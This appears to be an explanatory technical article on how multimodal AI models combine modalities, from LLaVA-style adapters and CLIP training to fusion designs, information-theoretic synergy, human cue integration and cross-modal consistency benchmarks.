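# How closely multimodal AI systems connect their modalities, and what fuller integration would require

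## How do present systems join text, images, sound and action?

A multimodal AI system takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound, touch or the movements of a robot arm. Each kind has its own format and is called a modality. An assistant that answers questions about a photograph is multimodal, as is a phone app that holds a spoken conversation. Almost all of these systems grew out of large language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, so engineers have had to find ways to get other modalities into a network built for text. These methods differ mainly in where the system first combines the modalities and how much of the original signal has been lost by that point.

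A language model works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one, and the model represents it as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. To handle pixels or sound waves, a system first uses an encoder, a network that turns raw input of one modality into vectors. These vectors usually have the wrong length for the language model and represent information differently from its own vectors, so a second, small trained network, the adapter (many papers write "projector" or "connector"), maps them into the space that the language model works in. The language model that receives them is called the backbone.

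Tokens exchange information through attention. At each layer of the backbone every token $i$ yields a query vector $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of the tokens open to it, and adds up their values in proportion to the match:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

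Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, and the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. The formula treats image and word tokens alike, so a word can attend to a patch of sky just as it attends to the previous word. But the formula does not guarantee this, and the model will still produce a fluent sentence when the weight on the picture is close to zero. Most language models also use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the order of the modalities matters.

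### One picture and one question

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, uses late fusion, in which each modality passes through its own encoder before the modalities are combined. This design is still common. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that most modern multimodal models still build on a pretrained visual encoder. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates LLaVA-1.5 with a photograph of a man and a question about the colour of his shirt, an example also used here.

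The software first pads the photograph to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels. This leaves fewer than one in a hundred of the pixels in a twelve-megapixel phone picture. It then cuts the square into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the same number for this model. The encoder, a vision transformer from OpenAI's CLIP, turns the patches into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Patches attend to one another inside the encoder, so the vector for a bit of sleeve also carries some information about the rest of the man. The question plays no part at this stage, so a question about the weather would produce the same 576 vectors.

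Next comes the adapter, a network of two layers. In the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 it lengthens each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) sets out. The first LLaVA made do with less. Its adapter, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), was a single matrix:

$$H_v = W\cdot Z_v$$

with $Z_v$ the encoder's output and $H_v$ the visual tokens. The number of tokens does not change, only their length. The program then puts the visual tokens and the question's tokens end to end, $X=[E_A;E_T]$ in the notation of *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), and the backbone processes the result like any other text. A question of 20 tokens makes a sequence of 596.

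Because the picture comes first and attention is causal, information flows from the image to the text but not back. The token for "shirt" can draw on the patches that show the shirt, but the backbone processes those patches the same way whatever the question is. The model then uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one ("Yellow"), appends it and repeats.

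Connecting the image encoder to the language model took little training. The LLaVA developers followed a recipe described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). They first froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the adapter, on captioned pictures, until the language model could reproduce a caption from the visual tokens. In the second stage they also trained the language model, on instructions about images. For LLaVA-1.5, the two stages used 558,000 and 665,000 examples and took about 26 hours in total on eight A100 processors. The yellow-shirt answer that Liu and colleagues print came after the first stage alone, before the developers had changed any of the language model's weights to handle images. One sample answer doesn't measure how well the system performs, but it gives an idea of how thin a working connection can be.

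The encoder puts out more numbers than it takes in, turning 338,688 pixel values into 589,824 numbers. Information is lost when the picture is shrunk beforehand and when the encoder ignores what it has learned to ignore. Some other models also reduce the number of tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 starts from a larger picture and averages 4,096 patch vectors down to 256, so that each token stands for sixteen patches. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) points out that a fixed grid uses many tokens on a blank wall and too few on a crowded corner, where detail is lost. To get around small input sizes, Liu and colleagues tried cutting a large picture into tiles, encoding each tile separately and adding the vectors of a shrunken copy of the whole picture.

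### What the encoder learned to keep

CLIP's encoder owes its habits to contrastive training, the method of Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder produces a vector $x_i$ for each picture, the text encoder a vector $y_j$ for each text, both scaled to length one, and the loss rewards high similarity for the $N$ true pairs and low similarity for the $N^2-N$ false ones:

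$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot y_j}{\tau}$$

The first term trains the model to find the right text for a picture, and the second to find the right picture for a text. The temperature $\tau$, which starts at 0.07 and is adjusted during training, sets how strongly the loss penalizes false pairs that score almost as high as the true one. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step involves over a billion false pairings.

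Radford and colleagues chose this method for its efficiency. They first trained a network to write the captions, but it learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words the captions contained. Replacing word prediction with the contrastive target made learning another four times faster.

When CLIP works alone, as in image search, image and text interact only through the dot product $x_i\cdot y_j$, after the model has reduced each image to one vector. *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (2021) calls this a "shallow-interaction design". Image and text vectors also tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap. The training loss rewards only what helps distinguish the right caption from 32,767 others. If captions on the web seldom mention which way a man is facing, training does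 little to make the encoder record it. LLaVA avoids part of this bottleneck by using the grid of patch vectors instead of the single image vector, though the same training shaped both.

### Other places to join

The oldest way of joining speech to a language model is the cascade. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and if the user expects a spoken reply, a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. The text model never processes the sound itself, and the transcript leaves out the tone of voice, the hesitations and the noise in the room. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) lists tone of voice among the nuances lost in the conversion. Cascades also have advantages. A developer can read the transcript, find the faulty component and replace it, and the text model gets the input it handles best. Criticism of cascades often comes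 from people selling an alternative. When Nvidia launched its open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in April 2026, it argued that separate models for separate modalities slow agents down and fragment their context, the business site Verdict reported. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is a late-fusion model, in which vision and audio encoders feed one backbone.

Early fusion goes further and does away with the encoders, so that one network processes all modalities from its first layers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) puts the two designs side by side in symbols:

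$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{late}}=\mathcal{G}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\{\mathcal{P}_i(E_i(m_i))\})\big),\qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{early}}=\mathrm{Transformer}\Big(\bigcup_i \mathcal{T}(m_i)\Big)$$

In the left-hand formula, each modality $m_i$ has its own encoder $E_i$ and adapter $\mathcal{P}_i$, and $\mathcal{G}$ is an output stage added at the end. The paper calls the backbone "blind" to the raw signal. In the right-hand formula, a single operation $\mathcal{T}$ puts every modality into one space at the outset. The paper uses "native" only for models whose parts are not joined together afterwards. Companies use the term more broadly, for any model trained on several modalities from the start, with or without encoders.

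Google's Gemma 4 family shows how loosely the label "natively multimodal" is used. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) applies it to the whole family, yet most sizes process images through encoders whose weights stay frozen during pretraining. Only the 12-billion-parameter model has no encoders. It replaces a 550-million-parameter vision encoder with a single matrix of 35 million parameters, which maps patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the backbone, and it takes in raw sound as 40-millisecond slices of 640 samples each. The linear map cannot preserve all the information in an image patch, because a colour patch of that size holds 6,912 numbers and the backbone's vectors have only 3,840. Sound avoids this loss because the 640 numbers in each slice fit easily. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains the change in terms of speed and memory and does not give closer integration of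 the senses as a reason.

Such a model may mix its modalities later than the diagram suggests. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) fed each of 1,000 speech recordings to Gemma 4 12B several times, with different text and pictures before it each time. If the model mixed modalities from the first layer, the vectors for the sound should have varied with the preceding text and pictures from the start. Instead, their similarity stayed well above 0.9, where 1 means no change, until layer 12 of 48, and then began to fall.

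A second test examined the same point by changing where the inputs meet. Harwath and colleagues ran the question, picture and sound through the early layers separately, joined them at a chosen layer and let the model continue. They used 1,142 questions from OmniBench, a test designed so that each question requires both the picture and the sound. Gemma kept its normal accuracy of 40.4% when the inputs were joined as late as layer 12, but joining them later lowered it to 25%, the level of guessing. Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from the company Thinking Machines, also kept its normal 43.8% up to layer 12 and then fell to about 37%. The first quarter of Gemma's layers therefore seems to act as an encoder, though nobody designed it as one. This test could miss a little early mixing, because normal accuracy is only about 15 points above chance, but its result matches that of the first test.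 Chen and colleagues found something similar in their own encoder-free models, whose shallow layers took over the visual processing. By extrapolation, these models should match encoder-based ones once training is large enough.

Chen and colleagues also observed when the model begins to connect images with text. Their training loss applied only to text tokens, so a visual token could improve only if some text token attended to it, and at first the visual tokens held nothing useful. Progress on multimodal data was slow for a long stretch. Then the loss dropped sharply, and at layer 12 of one model the share of attention going to visual tokens rose from 0.217 to 0.645. A model with a pretrained encoder skips this stage because the encoder's vectors are useful from the start. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) includes an intermediate design in its comparison, with no encoder in front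 but with vision-only branches inside the shared backbone.

Unified models generate images as well as interpreting them. The simplest kind treats a picture as text in another alphabet. A tokeniser replaces each region of the picture with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the model predicts the next token whether it is a word or a code. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) gives the loss for such a model, which for a mixed sequence of words and codes $u_1,\dots,u_n$ comes to:

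$$\text{loss}=-\big[\log p(u_1)+\log p(u_2\mid u_1)+\dots+\log p(u_n\mid u_1,\dots,u_{n-1})\big]$$

The backbone combines text and images at its first layer, after any image detail too fine for the codebook has been lost. Even with one formula, the model in that paper works differently depending on the task. When it answers questions about a picture, its attention to the image tokens is strong in the early layers and then drops steeply, but when it generates a picture, that attention continues through all the layers.

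Many models called unified still use separate components for text and images. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) groups unified models by how they generate images. Chameleon uses a single stream of tokens for both text and images. BLIP3-o passes the language model's vectors to a separate diffusion module, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. Bagel keeps different components for text and images within one model. *Tuna-2* (2026), by contrast, works directly with raw pixels both to interpret and to generate images, without a pretrained encoder.

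A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language backbone and train it further on recordings of robots at work. One way to produce movements is to divide the range of each motion into bins and have the model output the chosen bin as a token. With three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper, each step of the arm takes seven tokens. Another way is to attach a separate output network that turns the backbone's vectors into a smooth path. The instruction and images are combined at the same point as in the original model, and action is added last. The model still lacks the visual detail that the encoder dropped, bins round off any finer motion, and a robot with cameras as its only sensors has no record of contact force.

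### Qwen3.5-Omni

An omni model takes text, images, sound and usually video, and often answers in speech as well as text. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni in March 2026, and the Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the design in more detail than most companies disclose. The Geek's Russian-language report *Alibaba выпустила Qwen 3.8-Omni-Flash* covers a successor from September 2026 that accepts up to an hour of audio or video.

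Qwen3.5-Omni is a late-fusion model. Images and video frames go through a SigLIP2-type vision encoder inherited from the Qwen3.5 language model. For sound, the team trained a new encoder from scratch on 40 million hours of audio paired with text produced by Alibaba's speech recogniser. The software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which the encoder condenses into tokens that each cover about 160 milliseconds. Ten hours of audio, the advertised limit, therefore takes about 225,000 tokens, which fits within the model's 256,000-token window. Because the encoder learned from a speech recogniser's output, it may preserve words better than nonverbal sounds such as sighs, but the training recipe alone cannot settle that.

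The model also has to align video and audio in time. It numbers its audio and video tokens on a common clock with steps of 160 milliseconds. The team found that this numbering alone worked badly for long videos, so the model also relies on timestamps in seconds, written as ordinary text before each slice of video.

Two networks share the rest of the work. The Thinker is the backbone, which combines all the modalities and generates the text of the answer, and the Talker produces speech. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which introduced this division, likens the two to a brain and a mouth. Unlike a synthesiser at the end of a cascade, the Talker receives the Thinker's internal vectors along with the text, so it can fit loudness and emotion to the conversation.

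Text and speech run at different rates, and in earlier versions the mismatch led to skipped words and garbled numbers. The team's remedy, called ARIA, interleaves the two in one stream and never lets the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens exceed the ratio for the whole utterance. If a reply has 20 text tokens and 100 speech tokens, then after four text tokens the Talker may have produced at most 20 speech tokens.

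Pretraining began with the backbone locked, its weights taken from Qwen3.5, while the team trained first the adapters and then the encoders against it. Then they unlocked everything and trained on about 4 trillion tokens:

| Kind of data | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Audio | 1.99 |
| Images | 0.95 |
| Text | 0.92 |
| Video with sound | 0.29 |
| Video without sound | 0.14 |

A final training stage extended the sequences to 262,144 tokens. The team calls the model natively omnimodal and says it was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. However, video paired with sound makes up only about 7% of the tokens in the main stage.

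### What laboratories disclose

Makers of open models disclose many technical details. The Gemma 4 report lists the size of each encoder, the patch sizes and the number of chips, but describes the training data only in broad categories. Alibaba published the architecture of Qwen3.5-Omni, but released neither weights nor a licence at launch, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*.

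Much less is published about closed flagship models. The Gemma report's ranking of chat models as of June 2026 lists the type and parameter count of every open model, but leaves both blank for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* advertises the chance to "create anything from anything", starting with video. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, presents the newest version, dated 5 November 2026, in terms of its 15-second clips, better consistency and 30% lower price. These facts do not establish where the modalities meet. Researchers outside the companies have to infer that, and their conclusions differ. The survey of agentic frameworks classifies Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o as early fusion, while Harwath and colleagues cite the first Gemini as an example of parallel encoders. Both could be right, since the two Geminis are different generations.

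### The complaint

Critics say these systems connect their modalities only weakly. A model may give one answer to content presented as text and another to the same content presented as a picture or recording. It may also rely too heavily on one input, for example by answering from the wording of a question and neglecting the image beside it. Behavior that developers trained through text, such as declining a harmful request, may weaken when the request arrives in another form.

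After the first round of fine-tuning Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen team found "a substantial gap" between its answers to spoken questions and its answers to the same kind of question in writing. To address this, they trained the model to answer each spoken question with the answer it had given to the written version. However, attention lets any token draw on any earlier one, so a system with enough training might learn to combine modalities well whatever its architecture. A wrong answer about a picture also need not result from poor integration. If shrinking a photograph to 336 pixels has blurred the digits on a meter, a model may reason correctly from the wrong number, and a tighter connection between modalities at a later stage would not recover the digits.

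## What would count as full integration of modalities?

Just as a wrong meter reading need not come from poor integration, a right one need not come from good integration, because a model can guess it without looking. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a system has connected its inputs. Researchers have not settled on one definition of full integration, but the idea breaks down into five abilities that they can test separately. A fully integrated system would:

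1. give the same answer to the same content, whether it arrives as text, picture or sound;
2. use information that exists only in the combination of its inputs;
3. give each input a sensible weight when they conflict;
4. apply in one modality what it learned in another;
5. correct its perception by the results of its actions.

A system may have some of these abilities and lack others. Consistency is the easiest to measure, and several benchmarks now measure it, but a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent, so consistency is meaningful only when considered with accuracy. The inputs being compared must also contain the same information. If someone says "fine" through clenched teeth, the recording conveys a tone that the transcript lacks, and a model that gives different answers for the two may be right.

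### Information that exists only in the combination

Some tasks don't require a model to combine its inputs. Information theory offers a way to check whether a task does, by measuring in bits what each input contributes. One bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing an input $X$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$.

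Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits what two inputs provide into four parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either input. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information $S$ appears only when both are present. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, gives everyday examples: a smile during an obviously funny joke is redundant, while sarcasm can depend on a mismatch between the words and the way a person delivers them. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) describes synergy as the extent to which a prediction changes when both modalities are available instead of one. The parts fit together as follows, in the notation of *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023):

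$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2,\qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the decomposition needs one more rule. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, adopt one from Bertschinger and co-workers. It compares the real data with every imaginable dataset in which each input, taken alone, has the same relation to the answer, though the two inputs may pair up differently. Let $I^{*}$ be the least that the two inputs together reveal about the answer in any of these datasets. Synergy is whatever the real data contain beyond that:

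$$S=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I^{*}$$

The exclusive-or function is the purest case. Suppose a picture shows a lamp that is on or off, a recording contains a tone that is high or low, and two fair coin tosses decide which. The answer is 1 if the lamp is on or the tone is high, but 0 if both or neither hold:

| Lamp | Tone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| off | low | 0 |
| off | high | 1 |
| on | low | 1 |
| on | high | 0 |

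The answer is 1 half the time whether the lamp is on or off, so the picture alone carries 0 bits about the answer. The sound alone also carries 0 bits. Together they determine the answer, so they carry 1 bit. The formula gives the same result. If a third coin toss decided the answer instead, the statistics relating each input to the answer would be the same, but the two inputs together would carry no information about it, so $S=1-0=1$.

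A predictor trained only on the lamp and another trained only on the tone will both stay at 50% accuracy, however much data they get. Averaging their guesses doesn't help. This limits systems that combine finished guesses, but not late fusion like LLaVA's, where the encoders pass the state of the lamp and the pitch of the tone to the backbone to compare.

If the rule is changed so that the answer is 1 only when the lamp is on and the tone is high, the two inputs have 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, according to the exact values Liang and colleagues list. A program that always answers 0 still scores 75% without using either input, so a respectable score does not show that a system uses them.

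Liang and colleagues estimated the same quantities for real datasets. The figures below are in bits, with the two kinds of unique information added together.

| Dataset | Task | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | recognise a digit from image and sound | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| MIMIC | make predictions from hospital records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| MOSEI | judge sentiment in videos | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
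| MUStARD | detect sarcasm in videos | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| VQA 2.0 | answer questions about photographs | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.92 |
| CLEVR | answer questions about drawn scenes | 0.55 | 0.48 | 5.16 |

AV-MNIST has two modalities, but a model can do well on it using the image alone. VQA 2.0 requires a model to combine its inputs much more, because it pairs the same question with different pictures. Even there, one of the two inputs provides about a quarter of the total information by itself.

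The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. On artificial data whose answers depended only on the combination of inputs, the estimator used for the MIMIC, MOSEI and MUStARD figures gave 0.15 bits of synergy where the true value was 0.56, and 0.11 bits of redundancy where there was none. The results also depend on the choice of input variables. When Liang and colleagues described the same points by angle and distance instead of by two coordinates, the four parts changed greatly while the total stayed the same.

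They then trained ten types of fusion model and measured what information each had learned. Synergy averaged 0.21 bits, compared with 0.37 for unique and 0.41 for redundant information. These were specialised models trained separately on each dataset, so the averages may not apply to the large pretrained models of 2026. The same ranking is still plausible for any model, since it can learn redundant information from whichever input is easier.

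### Weighing inputs that disagree

Psychologists have a precise standard for combining two noisy measurements of one thing. Call the estimates from vision and touch $\hat S_V$ and $\hat S_H$, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$. If both are right on average and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the most precise unbiased estimate is a weighted sum, with weights in proportion to reliability, the inverse of variance:

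$$\hat S=w_V\hat S_V+w_H\hat S_H,\qquad w_V=\frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2+1/\sigma_H^2},\qquad w_H=1-w_V,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_H^2}$$

Suppose a block looks 10 cm long, with variance 1, and feels 11 cm long, with variance 4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives sight a weight of $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ and touch 0.2. The combined estimate is $0.8\times10+0.2\times11=10.2$ cm, with variance $4/5=0.8$, so adding touch improves on sight alone even though touch is less reliable. A plain average would give 10.5 cm with variance 1.25, which is worse than ignoring touch.

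The variance also shows when a system only appears to combine sight and touch. If a system relied on sight in 80% of trials and touch in the other 20%, its answers would also average 10.2 cm, but their variance would be 1.76. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues call this "cue switching" in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* (2019), and note that researchers generally regard the variance as the stricter test for that reason. Similarly, an AI model whose answers follow the picture 80% of the time and the text 20% of the time may never have combined them on any single question.

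People come close to the formula in some tasks. In the classic test, they looked at a ridge about 55 mm high while feeling it with finger and thumb, and judged which of two ridges was taller. The experimenters made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and added noise to the picture. When the picture was clear, judgments followed sight. As the noise grew, they shifted towards touch by roughly the amounts the formula predicted, even though the noise level changed unpredictably between trials. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* reports that people also adjust the weights when a tool changes how sensitive their touch is. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* finds reliability weighting within touch too, between signals from the skin and from the position of the fingers.

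A transformer's attention formula does not tie attention weights to the reliability of the input, so a model that gives less weight to a blurred photograph than to a sharp one has learned to do so.

Averaging also doesn't make sense when the inputs probably describe different things. If a block looks 10 cm long but feels 30 cm long, the hand may be holding a different block from the one in view. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* distinguishes full fusion, in which the two senses' estimates merge into one value, from partial integration, in which each estimate shifts towards the other but some difference remains. Many conflicts in AI tests have no midpoint. When a caption describes a red car and the photograph shows a blue one, the sensible response is to use the more reliable source or point out the conflict.

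### How well do people combine their senses?

The best-known demonstration that humans integrate modalities is an error in speech perception. In *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, McGurk and MacDonald (1976) showed adults a film of a woman whose lips formed "ga" while the soundtrack repeated "ba", and the adults reported hearing "da". With the two syllables swapped, most heard "bagba" or "gaba". When they listened without the film, they identified the syllables correctly.

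The McGurk effect was discovered by accident. In *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, MacDonald (2017) recalls suspecting a dubbing mistake until McGurk listened to the tape with his eyes closed and then open. In the first study, illusory responses ranged from 98% in adults to about 50% in children, and the rate varied with the syllables. People who experienced the effect continued to experience it after someone explained it to them. How the brain produces it is still an open question.

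Anyone who ignored the film would have identified the syllable correctly, so strong integration lowered accuracy here. Combining sight and sound usually helps, because lips and voice nearly always belong to the same utterance. An AI model doesn't need to reproduce the illusion to count as integrated. A model that could use lip movements to understand speech in a noisy room, and still report what was on the soundtrack alone, would do better than people.

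People don't always weight their senses optimally either. Meijer and colleagues asked 36 students to locate flashes and bursts of noise, after adjusting the size of the flash so that each student's sight and hearing were about equally reliable. The students relied on sight significantly more than the formula predicted, although their precision improved by about the predicted amount. One possible reason is that they weren't sure the flash and the noise had the same source. In *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, by Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019), the benefit of combining sight and sound fell short of the optimum for judgments of both rhythm and place. However, some apparent failures may come from the assumptions behind the prediction. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* points out that a person who combines cues optimally can miss the prediction if sensory noise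 isn't normally distributed.

Children take years to learn to combine their senses well. *Merging familiar and new senses to perceive and act in space* (Nardini, 2021) describes an experiment in a dark room with glowing landmarks, where people walked two sides of a triangle and then tried to return objects to where they had found them. Adults were more precise when they could use both the landmarks and the sense of their own movement than with either alone. Children of 4 and 8 were not, and their answers fitted a model in which they used only one cue on each try. *Late Development of Cue Integration Is Linked to Sensory Fusion in Cortex* (Dekker, Ban and colleagues, 2015) places the adult-like gain in precision at around 10 to 11 years. However, *The influence of intersensory discrepancy on visuo-haptic integration* found that 6-year-olds and adults responded in similar ways to conflicts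 between sight and touch.

Nardini's group trained adults to judge distance using an echo-like sound and a noisy picture. Within five sessions of about an hour each, the adults learned to combine the two signals and to change how much weight they gave each one as its reliability changed. This made their judgments more precise, though less so than optimal combination would have. Human performance is therefore a useful comparison for AI systems, but a poor upper limit on how well they could integrate modalities.

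### Transfer between modalities and correction by action

To test transfer, a researcher could teach a model a new fact in text only, ask about it with a picture, and compare the answer with that of a copy that never received the text. The fact must be new because the model may have been trained on older facts in both text and images. Some transfer clearly happens in loosely joined systems. Liang notes that language models pick up some visual knowledge without seeing images, and that CLIP's joint training on images and text often yields better encoders than training on either alone. Joint training can also degrade performance in one modality when information from another conflicts with it.

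Liang, of the MIT Media Lab, sets out a research programme for the next decade. Its three themes are sensing, which includes touch, smell and signals from the body; science, which includes better measures of how modalities interact; and synergy. He uses "synergy" to mean capabilities "greater than the sum of their parts", which is looser than the $S$ in the equations above and also covers people working with AI. One known training problem he lists is modality collapse, in which a model defaults to its dominant input and ignores the rest. He cites evidence that unified models can be harder to interpret and control, and he leaves the choice between unified and modular designs open.

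Correction by action helps when a sense is not right on average, as the weighting formula assumes it is. Suppose touch in the earlier example always reads 1 cm too long. The true length is then 10 cm, and the combined estimate is 0.2 cm too long even if the system sets the weights carefully. Comparing sight with touch shows that they disagree but not which is wrong. A robot can get evidence independent of both estimates by trying to fit the block into a gap of known width.

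Studies of children hint at why such calibration matters. *Development of Visuo-Auditory Integration in Space and Time* reports that before age 8, touch dominates judgments of size and vision dominates judgments of orientation, and suggests that children use the more robust sense to calibrate the other before they combine the two. Nardini reports that children under 8 combined sight and sound in a task that improved the calibration of each sense. Neither finding shows how much of this calibration depends on acting in the world.

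Liang also wants agents that learn quickly from feedback. He sees world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, as a way to train them. To meet this criterion, a model has to improve its next perception or action after a mistake, not just describe what went wrong.

### What do benchmark scores leave out?

*What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks test isolated tasks and reveal little about integration. It gives the example of earlier models that often answered "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in a picture, because bananas in their training data were mostly yellow. If 90 of 100 test pictures show yellow bananas, a model that ignores the pictures and always answers "yellow" scores 90%.

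Li and colleagues find four abilities particularly neglected: coherence over time and space, understanding of the physical world, consistency between modalities, and attention to the signals that matter. Consistency means, for example, that a model shouldn't describe the sound of breaking glass when the video shows the glass intact. Video benchmarks could test for this, but they often leave out the soundtrack. They rate ordinary image benchmarks low on multimodal integration, and robotics, driving and first-person video benchmarks high. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and robotics benchmarks can also have shortcuts that let a model score well without integrating modalities.

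Benchmark scores can also be too high because test questions leaked into the training data or because multiple-choice formats reward guessing when the picture is ambiguous. Public arenas where people vote for the better answer avoid fixed questions, but voters often prefer fluent or long replies to accurate ones. Li and colleagues recommend keeping some test material secret, refreshing it regularly and adding interactive tests in which a model must respond to a changing scene.

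An easier check is to rerun an existing benchmark with each input removed in turn. A fall in accuracy shows that the model was using the missing input, but not that it combined that input with another. If accuracy holds up, the inputs may be redundant. Among the models that Liang and colleagues tested, the loss from removing a modality correlated strongly with its unique information (0.8). Where unique information was close to zero, the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) but hardly at all with redundancy (0.01).

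The clearest evidence that a model combines modalities comes from questions like the one about the lamp and the tone, which it can't answer better than chance from either input alone. If the model fails, the tester can ask about the lamp and the tone separately. If it gets both of those right, it perceived the inputs well enough but failed to use them together.

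## Does a model give the same answer when the same content arrives in another form?

To test whether a model answers consistently across modalities, researchers have turned written questions into images, replaced some words in the questions with pictures, used fields such as chess that have both written and drawn notation, and matched recordings with pictures and descriptions. In all four kinds of test, some models changed their answers when the form changed. The size of the effect varies greatly, and part of it comes from how researchers made the paired versions.

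### The same question, typed and printed

In *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), van Sprang, Samson and colleagues gave 15 models a benchmark called REST. Each question came in three forms: typed text, an image of the same text, and a mixture with part typed and the rest in an image. Most questions came from existing tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science) and a set of mathematical word problems. The team also asked each model to transcribe the image, and the main results cover only the questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. This removes the simplest explanation for a difference, that the model misread the question.

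REST has two main measures. The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of questions that get the same answer in all three forms. The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) looks only at questions that the model solves in at least one form, and gives the share of those that it fails in another:

$$\text{RER}=\frac{N_{\text{same}}}{N},\qquad \text{CFR}=\frac{N_{\text{some}}-N_{\text{all}}}{N_{\text{some}}}$$

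Here $N$ is the number of questions, $N_{\text{same}}$ the number with three identical answers, $N_{\text{some}}$ the number solved in at least one form and $N_{\text{all}}$ the number solved in all three. Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions like this:

| Question | Correct | Text | Image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | D | B |
| 7 | C | C | C | A |
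| 8 | D | A | D | D |
| 9 | A | C | C | C |
| 10 | B | A | C | D |

The three answers agree on questions 1 to 5 and on question 9, so the RER is 6/10 = 60%. Question 9 counts even though the answer is wrong. The model solves questions 1 to 8 in at least one form but fails 6, 7 and 8 in another, so the CFR is 3/8 = 37.5%. Its accuracy is 70% in every form, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown no difference between the forms.

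Agreement across forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.3%, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached 84.7%. GPT-5-mini failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it could solve in another. Adding back the questions that models had transcribed wrongly changed no model's agreement by more than 1.6 percentage points, so misread text explains little of the inconsistency.

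Most models did better with typed text. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% with text and 77.0% with images, while GPT-5-mini scored 89.3% and 87.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored almost the same with text (83.3%) and images (83.5%), but it gave the same answer in all three forms on only 83.3% of the questions. Models could be similarly inconsistent in refusing harmful requests.

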